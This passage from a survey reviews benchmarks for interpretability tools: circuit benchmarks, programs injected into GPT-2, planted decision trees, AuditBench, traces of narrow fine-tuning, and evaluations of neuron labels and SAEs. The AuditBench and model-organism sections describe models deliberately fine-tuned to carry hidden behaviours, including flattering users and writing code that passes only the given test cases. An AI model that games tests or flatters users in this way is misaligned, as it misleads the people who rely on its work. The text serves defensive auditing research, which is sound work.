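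The poor results for plain EAP may be partly an artefact of the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. Very small gradients put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage, so these methods might do better on an ordinary network.

A newer method, CircuitLasso, does about as well as the better version of EAP, according to *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026). The two made the same number of errors on 11 of the 16 networks and differed by at most one on the rest. Missed connections made up about 81% of CircuitLasso's errors and 75% of EAP's. EAP averaged about 2.2 errors per network, of which 1.65 were missed connections. So when such a method leaves out a connection, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

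Researchers can't count a circuit's errors in ordinary networks, so they measure its faithfulness, here meaning how well it preserves the network's output when they replace everything outside it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used InterpBench to test this score. For ten of its networks, they made altered circuits of the same size by swapping some of the known components for others. They then compared each circuit's faithfulness score with how often it gave the same answer as the full network on new inputs. The known circuits agreed with the network at least 97% of the time.

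When the replacement activations came from other inputs, the worse of two altered circuits got the better faithfulness score in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the network. The results were far worse when the replacements were zeros. On one network, an altered circuit scored better than the known one in 72% of comparisons, even though these higher-scoring circuits agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often on average. Training may again explain part of this, since Gupta and colleagues never trained the networks to withstand zeroing. But the result shows that a discovery method could find the right circuit and then discard it because another scored better.

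The known answer is also more certain for components than for connections, because strict training replaces whole attention heads and MLPs. Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing connection of the known components, since the network might need some that were not listed. This makes the test more lenient. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), keeping all outgoing connections can make a circuit look better than it is, because its components can then use connections that the discovery method never identified.

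Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as a minimum standard because they think a method that fails it won't be faithful on large models. This seems reasonable for methods that don't depend on gradients. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because each network performs only one task, and *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that includes ordinary language models, describes the tasks as relatively simple. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, because the networks have too few features for the results to mean much.

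### Putting a known algorithm into a language model

In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) tried to produce a realistic network whose algorithm is known. They compiled three programs with Tracr and trained GPT-2-large, an older language model, to imitate the programs' internal variables. One program counts the letter "x", another adds two numbers, and the third checks whether each type of bracket in a string is balanced.

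The training objective has three parts. The first rewards correct answers. The second applies a linear map to GPT-2's activations in each layer and rewards similarity to the compiled network's activations. The third keeps GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text close to its original predictions. During training, Vergara-Browne and Soto also take the part of the activations that the linear map ignores and swap it between examples, so that the model can get the right answer only from the part that encodes the program's variables.

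The resulting models solved 99.9% of bracket problems, 99.2% of counting problems and 95.0% of additions correctly, and their predictions on ordinary text barely changed. The linear map could also translate their activations into the program's variables but, as with any probe, this doesn't show that the model uses those variables. Vergara-Browne and Soto therefore added noise to the directions that encode the answer and, for comparison, to an equal number of random directions. Noise in the answer directions did more damage, but they report this test only for the bracket task.

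A stronger test is whether the model behaves like the program on unfamiliar inputs. The table compares the model with one fine-tuned on the same task without the program, using inputs that the compiled program always gets right.

| Task and inputs | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets: one closing bracket missing | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Addition: carrying through every digit, as in 299 + 1 | 47.8% | 49.1% |
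| Counting: only "x" | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting: "z" in place of "y" | 4.6% | 3.0% |

The last row shows the clearest failure. The program counts only "x", so changing the other letter should make no difference, but accuracy fell from over 99% to below 5%. The model therefore isn't running the program on these inputs. Vergara-Browne and Soto acknowledge that they haven't fully injected the algorithms.

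The bracket model generalised much better, but it didn't quite match the program either, since it was right 99.1% of the time on strings with a fourth type of bracket, which the compiled program can't handle. An interpretability tool that failed to find the program in the counting or addition model might well be correct. The same failure on the bracket model would be stronger evidence against the tool, at least for inputs like those in training.

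### Same outputs, different mechanisms

Even if a network matched the program on every possible input, it might work differently. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) considers addition modulo $p$, where the answer is the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by $p$. One system stores a separate answer for every pair $(a,b)$, and another applies a single rule to all pairs. They can give identical answers with identical confidence, so fidelity can't distinguish them. Editing them can, because changing a single stored answer doesn't affect the rest, while changing the rule affects every pair.

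Lžičař quantifies this by counting the independent ways small changes to each system can alter its predictions. For $p = 5$, there are 25 pairs with five possible answers each. The probabilities of the five answers must add up to 1, so only four can vary independently, and the lookup table allows $25 \times 4 = 100$ independent changes. The shared rule applies the same four changes to every pair, so it allows only 4. In general, the lookup table allows $p^2(p-1)$ independent changes and the shared rule allows $p-1$.

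Counting independent changes doesn't reveal which mechanism a trained network has learned. Lžičař trained an ordinary network on the task and measured 100 independent changes for $p = 5$, the same number as for a lookup table. When he allowed only changes that treat all pairs alike, the count for the same network was 4. Networks with random weights gave the same two numbers. The count depends on which changes the researcher allows, and the researcher needs other evidence to justify that choice.

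For a test with a known answer, Lžičař used Tracr to compile two programs that detect the letter "a" followed by "b", one directly and the other in smaller steps. The programs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of up to four letters. At four intermediate steps, he removed the pair of directions the compiler had used and recorded how the output changed. He then tested whether small adjustments along various pairs of directions could account for this change on strings not used for fitting. The error was essentially zero for the compiler's own pair and at least 0.67 for pairs belonging to other variables.

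The compiler's pair was expected to succeed, because the change to be explained came from removing that same pair. Whether wrong pairs fail is more informative, and some did not. Among 500 random pairs, the typical error was about 0.6, but the best had errors between 0.009 and 0.058. A researcher who kept the best of many candidates would therefore find a wrong pair that looks almost right. At the final output, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct one. At the intermediate steps, the test distinguished the correct pair from the alternatives when Lžičař adjusted the two directions separately. When he also let them mix, it failed to do so at three of the four steps.

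## Language models with planted rules and behaviours

Each InterpBench network performs one small task. To test tools on a general-purpose language model, researchers fine-tune it (continue its training on new examples) until it follows a rule or shows a behaviour they chose. They then show an investigator, usually another language model, some of the model's answers and the output of an interpretability tool, and measure whether the tool helps the investigator recover the rule or predict new answers. Researchers call these fine-tuned models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

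An interpretability tool should be compared with an investigator who has the same answers from the model but no tool. If asking the model would reveal its rule, a tool could seem successful without adding anything. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder and designed their benchmark to control for it.

### A planted decision tree

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes-or-no questions about whether to buy a car or watch a film, or whether a request violates a safety policy. Each question describes a case using ten named fields. For cars, these are brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price. Five fields have two possible values each, and the other five are numbers.

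Each copy learned a randomly sampled decision tree of depth $d$ between 1 and 4. To make a tree, the experimenters picked $d$ of the ten fields and built a full tree in which every path tests each of those fields once. They assigned random answers to the leaves, requiring that 40 to 60% of cases get a "yes". They then trained the copy on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 phrasings, and kept it only if it answered more than 95% of new cases correctly in an unfamiliar phrasing.

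The planted tree is an external reference with the same form as a surrogate tree. TREPAN fits its tree to the answers of an existing network, so nobody knows whether its splits are right. Here the experimenters planted the tree themselves, so they can check whether an investigator's rule uses the right fields as well as whether it gives the right answers.

To control what the model reveals about itself, the researchers trained some copies to give only the answer, others to add a true explanation, and others to add a false one that cites unrelated fields.

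The investigator sees ten cases with the model's answers. One language model, GPT-5.1, writes down a rule, and another, GPT-4.1, applies it to 90 further cases. Only the extra information differs between conditions:

- **Gradients** estimate how much a small change to each field's tokens would affect the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Relevance patching is a refined version that changes how the calculation passes back through the network.
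- **The logit lens** converts activations in intermediate layers into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. A related method finds the input tokens that the activations most resemble.
- **SAE latents** come with automatic descriptions, and the experimenters rank them by their estimated effect on the answer.
- **Circuit tracing** produces a graph of how learned features affect one another and the answer.
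- **Prompting for a reason** starts the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and records the next ten tokens. It needs no access to the network's internals.

The table gives average accuracy on the 90 new cases. The last column is the F1 score for naming the fields in the planted tree, for models trained without explanations. Tree voting is a conventional program that samples decision trees consistent with the ten answers and takes a majority vote.

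| Extra information | Accuracy: no explanation | Accuracy: true explanation | Accuracy: false explanation | Field F1: no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Token similarity | 74.6% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 62.4% |
| SAE latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
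| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| Prompting for a reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Tree voting (no language model) | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 68.0% |

Asking the model to explain itself worked better than any tool for inspecting its internals if it had learned to give true explanations, but worse than having no extra information if it had learned to give false ones. Relevance patching helped in all three conditions, while SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Relevance patching's lead over using no tool grew to about 10 percentage points with three example answers instead of ten and no true explanations.

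The result for tree voting complicates this picture. It has no access to the network, but it did about as well as gradients, and with false explanations it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. Knowing that the rule was a decision tree was therefore worth roughly as much as seeing the gradients. This matters for a bound that Zhong and colleagues prove. Let $D$ be the ten cases with answers, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the answer to a new case $X$. For the best possible investigator, the gain in accuracy from the tool is at most

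$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about the answer beyond what the investigator already has. If the tool reveals nothing new, the best investigator gains nothing. But GPT-5.1 was not the best possible investigator, since tree voting got more out of the same ten answers. A real investigator could improve just because a tool helped it use those answers better.

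The field scores are stronger evidence that relevance patching provides new information, because it beat tree voting by about 10 points on that measure. Its advantage over no tool was more than 20 points for trees of depths 3 and 4. At depth 4, the field score was 56.7% with relevance patching and 34.0% with no tool, but accuracy differed less, at 60.8% and 57.2%. A tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves, so ten examples can't show the answer at every leaf even if the investigator knows all four fields.

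### Why most of the tools did not help

To study the tools without relying on GPT-5.1, Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output into an importance score for each of the five two-valued fields in the car models, then measured what explained the variation in the scores. For relevance patching, whether a field was in the rule explained 56% of the variation beyond what the field's name and value explained, compared with 19% for gradients and 2% for the logit lens. Almost half the variation in the logit lens scores came from which field was being scored, regardless of the rule. The logit lens therefore mostly reflected what the input was about, which the investigator could already read.

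For SAE latents ranked by gradient, membership in the rule explained only 0.1%. The models may still have contained suitable directions. Other researchers had trained the SAEs before the rules were planted, so the SAEs may have had no latent for what the fine-tuning added. The scores also counted only latents whose automatic descriptions mentioned the field, so they would have left out a useful latent with a bad description.

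Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, an AI programming agent, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator. After 78 experiments, it had raised accuracy on the car models from the 80.7% achieved with relevance patching to 82.7%, but had found no new source of information.

### Planted trees that collapse

A planted tree can depend on fewer fields than it appears to. Suppose a tree of depth 2 sends a quarter of all cases to each of its four leaves. Balanced answers require two "yes" leaves and two "no" leaves, which can be arranged in six ways. In two of these, the two leaves on each side of the first split match, so the second field never matters. In another two, the first field never matters if both sides split the second field in the same way. Between a third and two thirds of these trees should therefore depend on only one field.

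Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found this in 80 of the car models. One field was enough to reproduce the rule on all 100 test cases for 10 of the 20 trees of depth 2 and 2 of the 20 trees of depth 3. If the F1 score counts the idle field in a tree of depth 2 as part of the rule, an investigator who names only the field that matters gets a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67. This affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between tools, because every tool was tested on the same trees.

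### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours that are harder to define exactly, such as flattering the user or being sceptical of AI regulation. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. An investigating agent could chat with a model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any described the behaviour.

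The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, and in 51.6% to 58.0% of runs with the three best tools. All three were black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, and in each a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. The same techniques did no better than chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

White-box tools, which read or change activations, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of models but lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points in two others. The best of these tools were one form of steering, which adds a vector to the activations, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit. The groups differed only in how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models, so a benchmark with a single training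 method could have made the white-box tools look either helpful or harmful.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones, because fine-tuning on a narrow topic can leave unusually obvious traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 fine-tuned models with the originals. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they calculated the average difference in activations,

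$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\big],$$

over 10,000 passages $x$ of ordinary web text. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When they converted its average difference into words, "Culinary" was among the most likely. When they added the difference to the model's activations, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced text about cake baking.

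An agent with this information identified the general topic of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without it did so for 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts instead of five.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, shifting all activations towards "cake" improves predictions on those documents, and the training set has no other documents on which the shift would make predictions worse. They tested this by restoring the original model's activations along the direction of the difference. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse for all three models, and predictions on ordinary text got better for two of them. Broad training for chat left little or no trace, so the objection has some empirical support.

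They recommend mixing in unrelated text, which greatly weakened the traces. But Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that mixing did not reliably make behaviours harder to detect. They tested activation oracles on eight pairs of models. Mixing substantially lowered the oracles' success rate in two pairs, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four. The results may differ because Szablewski and colleagues adjusted training so that the models in each pair showed the behaviour about equally often. In the earlier experiments, mixing also weakened some models' belief in the false facts, which could have made the traces fainter.

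Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as bringing up submarines in military discussions. The results varied widely between methods, even with the behaviours matched in strength. They also trained new models on the answers of models that already had a behaviour. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 16.3% of cases for these new models, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance during training probably doesn't explain the gaps.

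Failures on planted models may be more trustworthy than successes, since the traces make the task easier. Zhong and colleagues similarly argue that tools which fail in such a favourable setting are unlikely to work in harder ones. Wang and colleagues' results give a reason for caution. The released car models had almost no readable trace of the kind described above, with only about 1.4% of the decoded words relating to the training, but they had lost general ability, scoring 14% lower than the original model on a test of chat quality.

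Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models on the same rules with a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This restored much of the lost ability. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities improved most, so damage from fine-tuning may have made it look worse than it would on an undamaged model. The evidence is only a correlation, and it was not significant for any single measure of ability after correction for multiple tests. Still, it suggests that an unrealistic model can make a tool look worse as well as better.

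### Behaviour that nobody planted

The most direct response is to test tools on natural behaviour. Nobody knows its true causes, but researchers can change the prompt and observe what happens. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this approach in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. In one example, Gemma-3-27B read a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)` and gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 responses. After an investigating agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had apparently caused it.

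Their system collected responses to thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and a language model picked out unexpected behaviours. An agent then ran about 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. From these, Karvonen and colleagues took claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points, false if it was at most 15, and left out anything in between. With 30 responses before and after the edit, the standard error of the change is at most

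$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{30} + \frac{0.25}{30}} \approx 0.13,$$

or 13 points, so a change of 50 points is very unlikely to be noise. The label doesn't depend on whether the agent's explanation was right, which makes it an external reference.

A second agent saw the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an SAE, or a natural-language autoencoder, which is trained to describe activations in words. None of the tools improved the estimates over reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for predicting agents from three companies, and a long automated search for better prompts and settings didn't help.

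The outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal relationship for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour. On the planted trees, the logit lens similarly reflected which fields were present but not which ones mattered.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of tool succeed on fine-tuned models because the planted behaviour shows up as something absent from the prompt, such as a secret word. The cause of a natural behaviour is often a phrase in the prompt itself, so finding it in the activations isn't surprising. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differ. The tests on planted behaviours involve finding an unknown behaviour, while those on natural behaviours involve predicting the effect of a proposed edit. Running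 the edit-prediction test on models with planted behaviours would help to separate the effect of planting from the effect of the task.

The study also leaves out the kind of tool that helped most with planted trees. It covers only tools that read activations, and excludes steering and other interventions because using them is close to running the experiment whose result the agent is supposed to predict. Gradients are a borderline case, since they estimate the effect of a small change to the input. It is still unknown whether they would help predict natural behaviour.

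### Useful tools and correct concepts

All of these benchmarks measure how useful a tool is to an investigator, which can differ from whether its concepts are correct. In AuditBench, one planted behaviour was to write code that handles only the specific test cases in a problem. SAE latents gave the agent a relevant clue, the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A low success rate in such a case reflects the agent's performance more than the SAE's.

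An incorrect rule can also be useful. Wang and colleagues ran the same investigator five times with relevance patching on a car model whose tree used fuel economy, interior and horsepower. The accuracy of the resulting rules ranged from 47% to 87%. The most accurate rule used interior, fuel economy and price, so it wrongly included price and omitted horsepower. It might satisfy someone who wanted only to predict the model's answers, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether price influenced them.

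A tool's output can be correct and relevant without being needed. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models. Both models named the published cause within their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The autoencoder may still have provided evidence for the right hypothesis, but an investigator would probably have thought of it anyway.

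Recovering a planted tree perfectly shows only how the model's answers depend on the fields. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the fine-tuned models store their rules as trees. The training specifies what the model should answer but not how it computes the answer, so a planted tree, unlike a compiled program, can't be used to confirm that a concept is one of the network's own units.

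## Concepts labelled by people or defined by a task

Fine-tuning a network to follow a planted rule changes the network. To study a network without changing it, researchers can compare it with concepts that people have labelled in ordinary data, such as striped regions in photos. Positions in chess and Othello also provide labels from outside the network, but the rules of the game determine what is on every square. In photos and text, people must choose which concepts to label, and they sometimes label them wrongly.

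### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, combined five collections of labelled images into one dataset with over a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. People had outlined most of the concepts in the images. The method scores each unit of an image classifier (a convolutional filter) as a detector for each concept:

1. It finds the activation level that unit $k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of all image locations.
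2. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of image $x$ and marks the region $M_k(x)$ above that level.
3. It compares this region with $L_c(x)$, the region labelled with concept $c$.

The score is the intersection over union (IoU), summed over the images:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

A unit counts as a detector for its best concept if the IoU is above 0.04, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect. This threshold is lenient. Suppose a unit is active on 0.5% of all pixels, stripes cover 1%, and the two overlap on 0.1%. The IoU is $0.1/(0.5 + 1 - 0.1)$, or about 0.07, so the unit counts as a stripe detector even though 80% of the region where it's active isn't striped.

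For common concepts, however, the threshold can be impossible to reach. If black covers more than 12.5% of pixels, a unit active on 0.5% of pixels has an IoU below $0.5/12.5 = 0.04$, even if all of those pixels are black.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether the score depends on looking at individual units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, making each new unit a mixture of the old ones. The number of detected concepts fell by 80%. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it and produce the same outputs, so a layer can score badly while containing the same information as one that scores well.

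Bau and colleagues also showed people the 15 image patches that most activated a unit and asked whether the unit's label described most of them. In the last layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the 37% figure to their dataset, which had too few colour and texture concepts to describe most first-layer units.

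### Missing labels and extra labels

Showing people only the most active patches makes overly general labels look correct. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates this with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that are active | IoU |
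|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU identifies the right label. The first measure, which people judge when they see only active patches, can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second can't distinguish "pet" from "dog".

The researchers tested each measure in two ways. The missing-labels test removes a random half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too specific. The extra-labels test adds the concept's label to random inputs until the concept has about twice as many labels, which makes it too general. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. The researchers required a drop of more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both real ones and idealised ones that matched a concept perfectly.

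Of 18 measures, only five clearly passed: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because they handle rare concepts badly. Suppose a concept occurs in one image out of 2,000 and a neuron detects it perfectly. Labelling twice as many images as containing the concept lowers the accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, but it halves the IoU.

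Correlation passed the extra-labels test on uniformly sampled inputs but failed it on mixtures of highly activating and random inputs. Some auto-interpretability scores calculate correlation on such mixtures. With 25 inputs of each kind, the random half would have only about a 1% chance of including any of the extra labels in this example.

The researchers also compared the measures on neurons with known concepts, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for one class. They scored each measure on how reliably it ranked correct neuron-label pairs above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation scored 0.88, IoU and F1 scored 0.81, and the share of active inputs that fit the label scored 0.67. IoU probably did worse than correlation because it ignores how strongly a neuron is active. Hidden neurons may not match any label as closely,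 so a measure that does well here could still do poorly on them.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Even a good measure of overlap can't distinguish a latent that responds to a concept from one that responds to something that occurs with it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) address this by editing images. They trained SAEs on the activations of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and matched the latents with labelled bird attributes, such as a striped belly, and with labelled objects in everyday scenes.

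For each concept, they either took the single latent with the highest F1 or built a group of up to three. To build a group, they chose the latent that best matched the concept, set aside the images it covered, and looked for another latent to cover the rest. They stopped when adding a latent no longer improved the group's F1. The group counts as active if any of its latents is active.

Groups matched the labels better than single latents did. Groups work well when an SAE has divided a concept into cases, such as striped bellies on small birds and on large ones. They don't work for an example that Klotz and colleagues give, in which one latent responds to stripes and another to bellies. Detecting a striped belly then requires both latents to be active, but the group is active when either one is.

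Larger dictionaries match more labels by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They then test the matches on pairs of images that differ in one attribute. An image generator changed, for example, a bird's belly from solid to striped while keeping the rest of the picture the same, and the researchers removed failed edits by hand. The score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

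where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the group for the new attribute is active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the old attribute. If the "striped" group switches on in 60% of pairs and the "solid" group switches off in 40%, the score is $0.6 - (-0.4) = 1$. The maximum is 2.

Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero on this test. Some older metrics were much worse at distinguishing them from trained SAEs, and one scored an untrained SAE higher than the trained ones.

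The edits also exposed bad matches that comparison with the labels had not. For TopK SAEs on the bird photos, the matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 latents, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply, possibly because attributes correlate with species. A large dictionary may have latents for individual species, and the latents for a few species with striped bellies could together match "striped belly" fairly well. Painting stripes on a different species would not activate any of those latents.

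Across SAEs, a better match correlated with a higher TAPAScore on the birds. On the everyday scenes, the correlation was close to zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents, so a good match there was a poor indicator of how the latents would respond when an object disappeared.

### SAE probes and ordinary probes

Labels can also show whether an SAE helps with a practical task. Sparse probing tracked SAE quality fairly well on planted features, but it doesn't show whether detecting a concept requires an SAE. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared these SAE probes with five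 kinds of ordinary probe trained directly on the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B.

To imitate a practitioner's choice, they selected the method with the best validation score for each task and measured its performance on test data. They did this once with only the ordinary probes and once with the SAE probes added. An SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 tasks, but adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score, which may be another case of the winner's curse.

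Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes gave no overall benefit with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong training labels, although they had expected SAEs to help more in such difficult conditions. The probes also generalised worse to unfamiliar inputs.

An earlier study found a small advantage for SAE probes, but this may have come from a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes using every token in a text beat ordinary probes using only the last token on 19.6% of tasks. When the ordinary probes also used every token, this fell to 8.7%.

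These results are evidence against using current SAEs for classification, but weaker evidence that the latents are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

### Supervised dictionaries

An ordinary probe finds one direction per label, whereas an SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compare them more fairly by building a whole dictionary from labels. They use a task in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object.

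They describe each sentence by three attributes: the indirect object's name, the subject's name (John), and which of the two comes first. The vector for each value of an attribute is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus the overall average. For the indirect object,

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO}=\text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

Adding the three relevant vectors to the overall average gives an approximate reconstruction of the activation. Changing Mary to Mike is then simple arithmetic:

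$$a_{\text{edited}} = a - u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mike}}.$$

An edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next word as it does when the researchers insert the activation from a sentence that really contains Mike.

An SAE might represent the same information differently, so Makelov and colleagues don't require one latent per name. For each edit, they search for at most two latents to remove or add that bring the activation closest to its target. They also measure how much of the original activation the edit removes. Without this check, an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and positions, about 100,000 latents, could succeed by replacing everything at once.

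Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) concluded in the first version of their paper that SAEs fell short of supervised dictionaries. Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, then found that TopK SAEs, a newer design, almost matched the supervised dictionaries. The 2025 version of the first paper reports the same for edits with two latents.

The good results come from SAEs trained only on sentences from this task. The researchers also set the TopK SAEs to use three latents at a time, matching the number of attributes. SAEs of the older design trained on ordinary web text often needed changes to 32 or more latents before an edit had a clear effect. They did about as well as task-trained SAEs whose directions the researchers froze at random values.

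A supervised dictionary is only partly an external reference. People choose the attributes, but the vectors are averages of the network's own activations. Makelov and colleagues also took the attributes from an earlier analysis of how GPT-2 Small does this task, tried alternatives, and kept the set that worked well. Each vector has an F1 of 1 with its label by construction, so this score is no evidence that the vectors are right. The editing test is better evidence because it could have failed. If an attribute had no linear trace in the activations, its vectors would shrink towards zero as the data grew, and edits with them would do nothing.

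The averages can also mix attributes. If Mary always came first in the sentences, the "Mary" vector would include information about position. Names and positions are independent in this task, but for other tasks Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors together by regression. In *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, a post about the work, they accept that the vectors may not be the "true" features but argue that the vectors are highly compatible with the model's computation.

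Finding suitable attributes takes a lot of work for each new task. *SAGE* (2024) proposes a way to build such dictionaries for larger models without a prior analysis of the task.

### Published explanations as a reference

The earlier analysis of GPT-2 Small is people's interpretation of experiments. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, examined the use of such interpretations as the right answers. They built an agent from the language model Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the parts of a network involved in a task. The agent designed experiments, explained what each part did, and grouped parts with similar functions. Another language model, GPT-5, then judged whether its explanations matched those in six published analyses.

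The agent did fairly well, but some of the disagreements may have been errors in the reference. For example, one paper described an attention head in a small Pythia model as attending to the previous token, but in 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

Agreement was also hard to interpret, because Claude had memorised at least one of the published analyses. When Haklay and colleagues asked about the name-completion task without giving it any experimental results, Claude listed the attention heads involved, with their layers, numbers and functions. Reading its answers from the evaluation would not have exposed this, because they never mentioned recognising the task, were imperfect, and mostly avoided the paper's terminology. For a different task, Claude guessed an explanation close to the published one.

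Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled copies to find out how much the agent relied on memory. Performance dropped substantially when more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so the agent was using the experiments. It hardly dropped when less was shuffled, perhaps because the real pattern was still visible or because the agent filled the gaps from memory.

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, giving one the weights of the other should barely change the model's predictions. They measure this change for every pair of heads and calculate a silhouette score, which is higher when heads are more similar to their own group than to other groups. Random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groups scored higher on all five tasks, but their scores ranged from 0.21 for name completion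 in GPT-2 Small to only 0.02 for a task about coloured objects. Some published groups may therefore be poor standards for judging an agent.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

When a tool finds no match for a label, it may have missed a concept that the network has. This happened in one attention head in GPT-2 Small. Supervised vectors showed that the head represents both names in a sentence, and removing the information about either name changed the model's preference between them by a similar amount, so the model uses both. But the SAEs in the 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues found latents for many indirect objects and few subjects. The vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, the SAEs found more of the subjects.

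As with the board games, comparing a tool with a probe provides similar evidence. In Klotz and colleagues' experiments, linear probes matched the labels much better than any SAE did.

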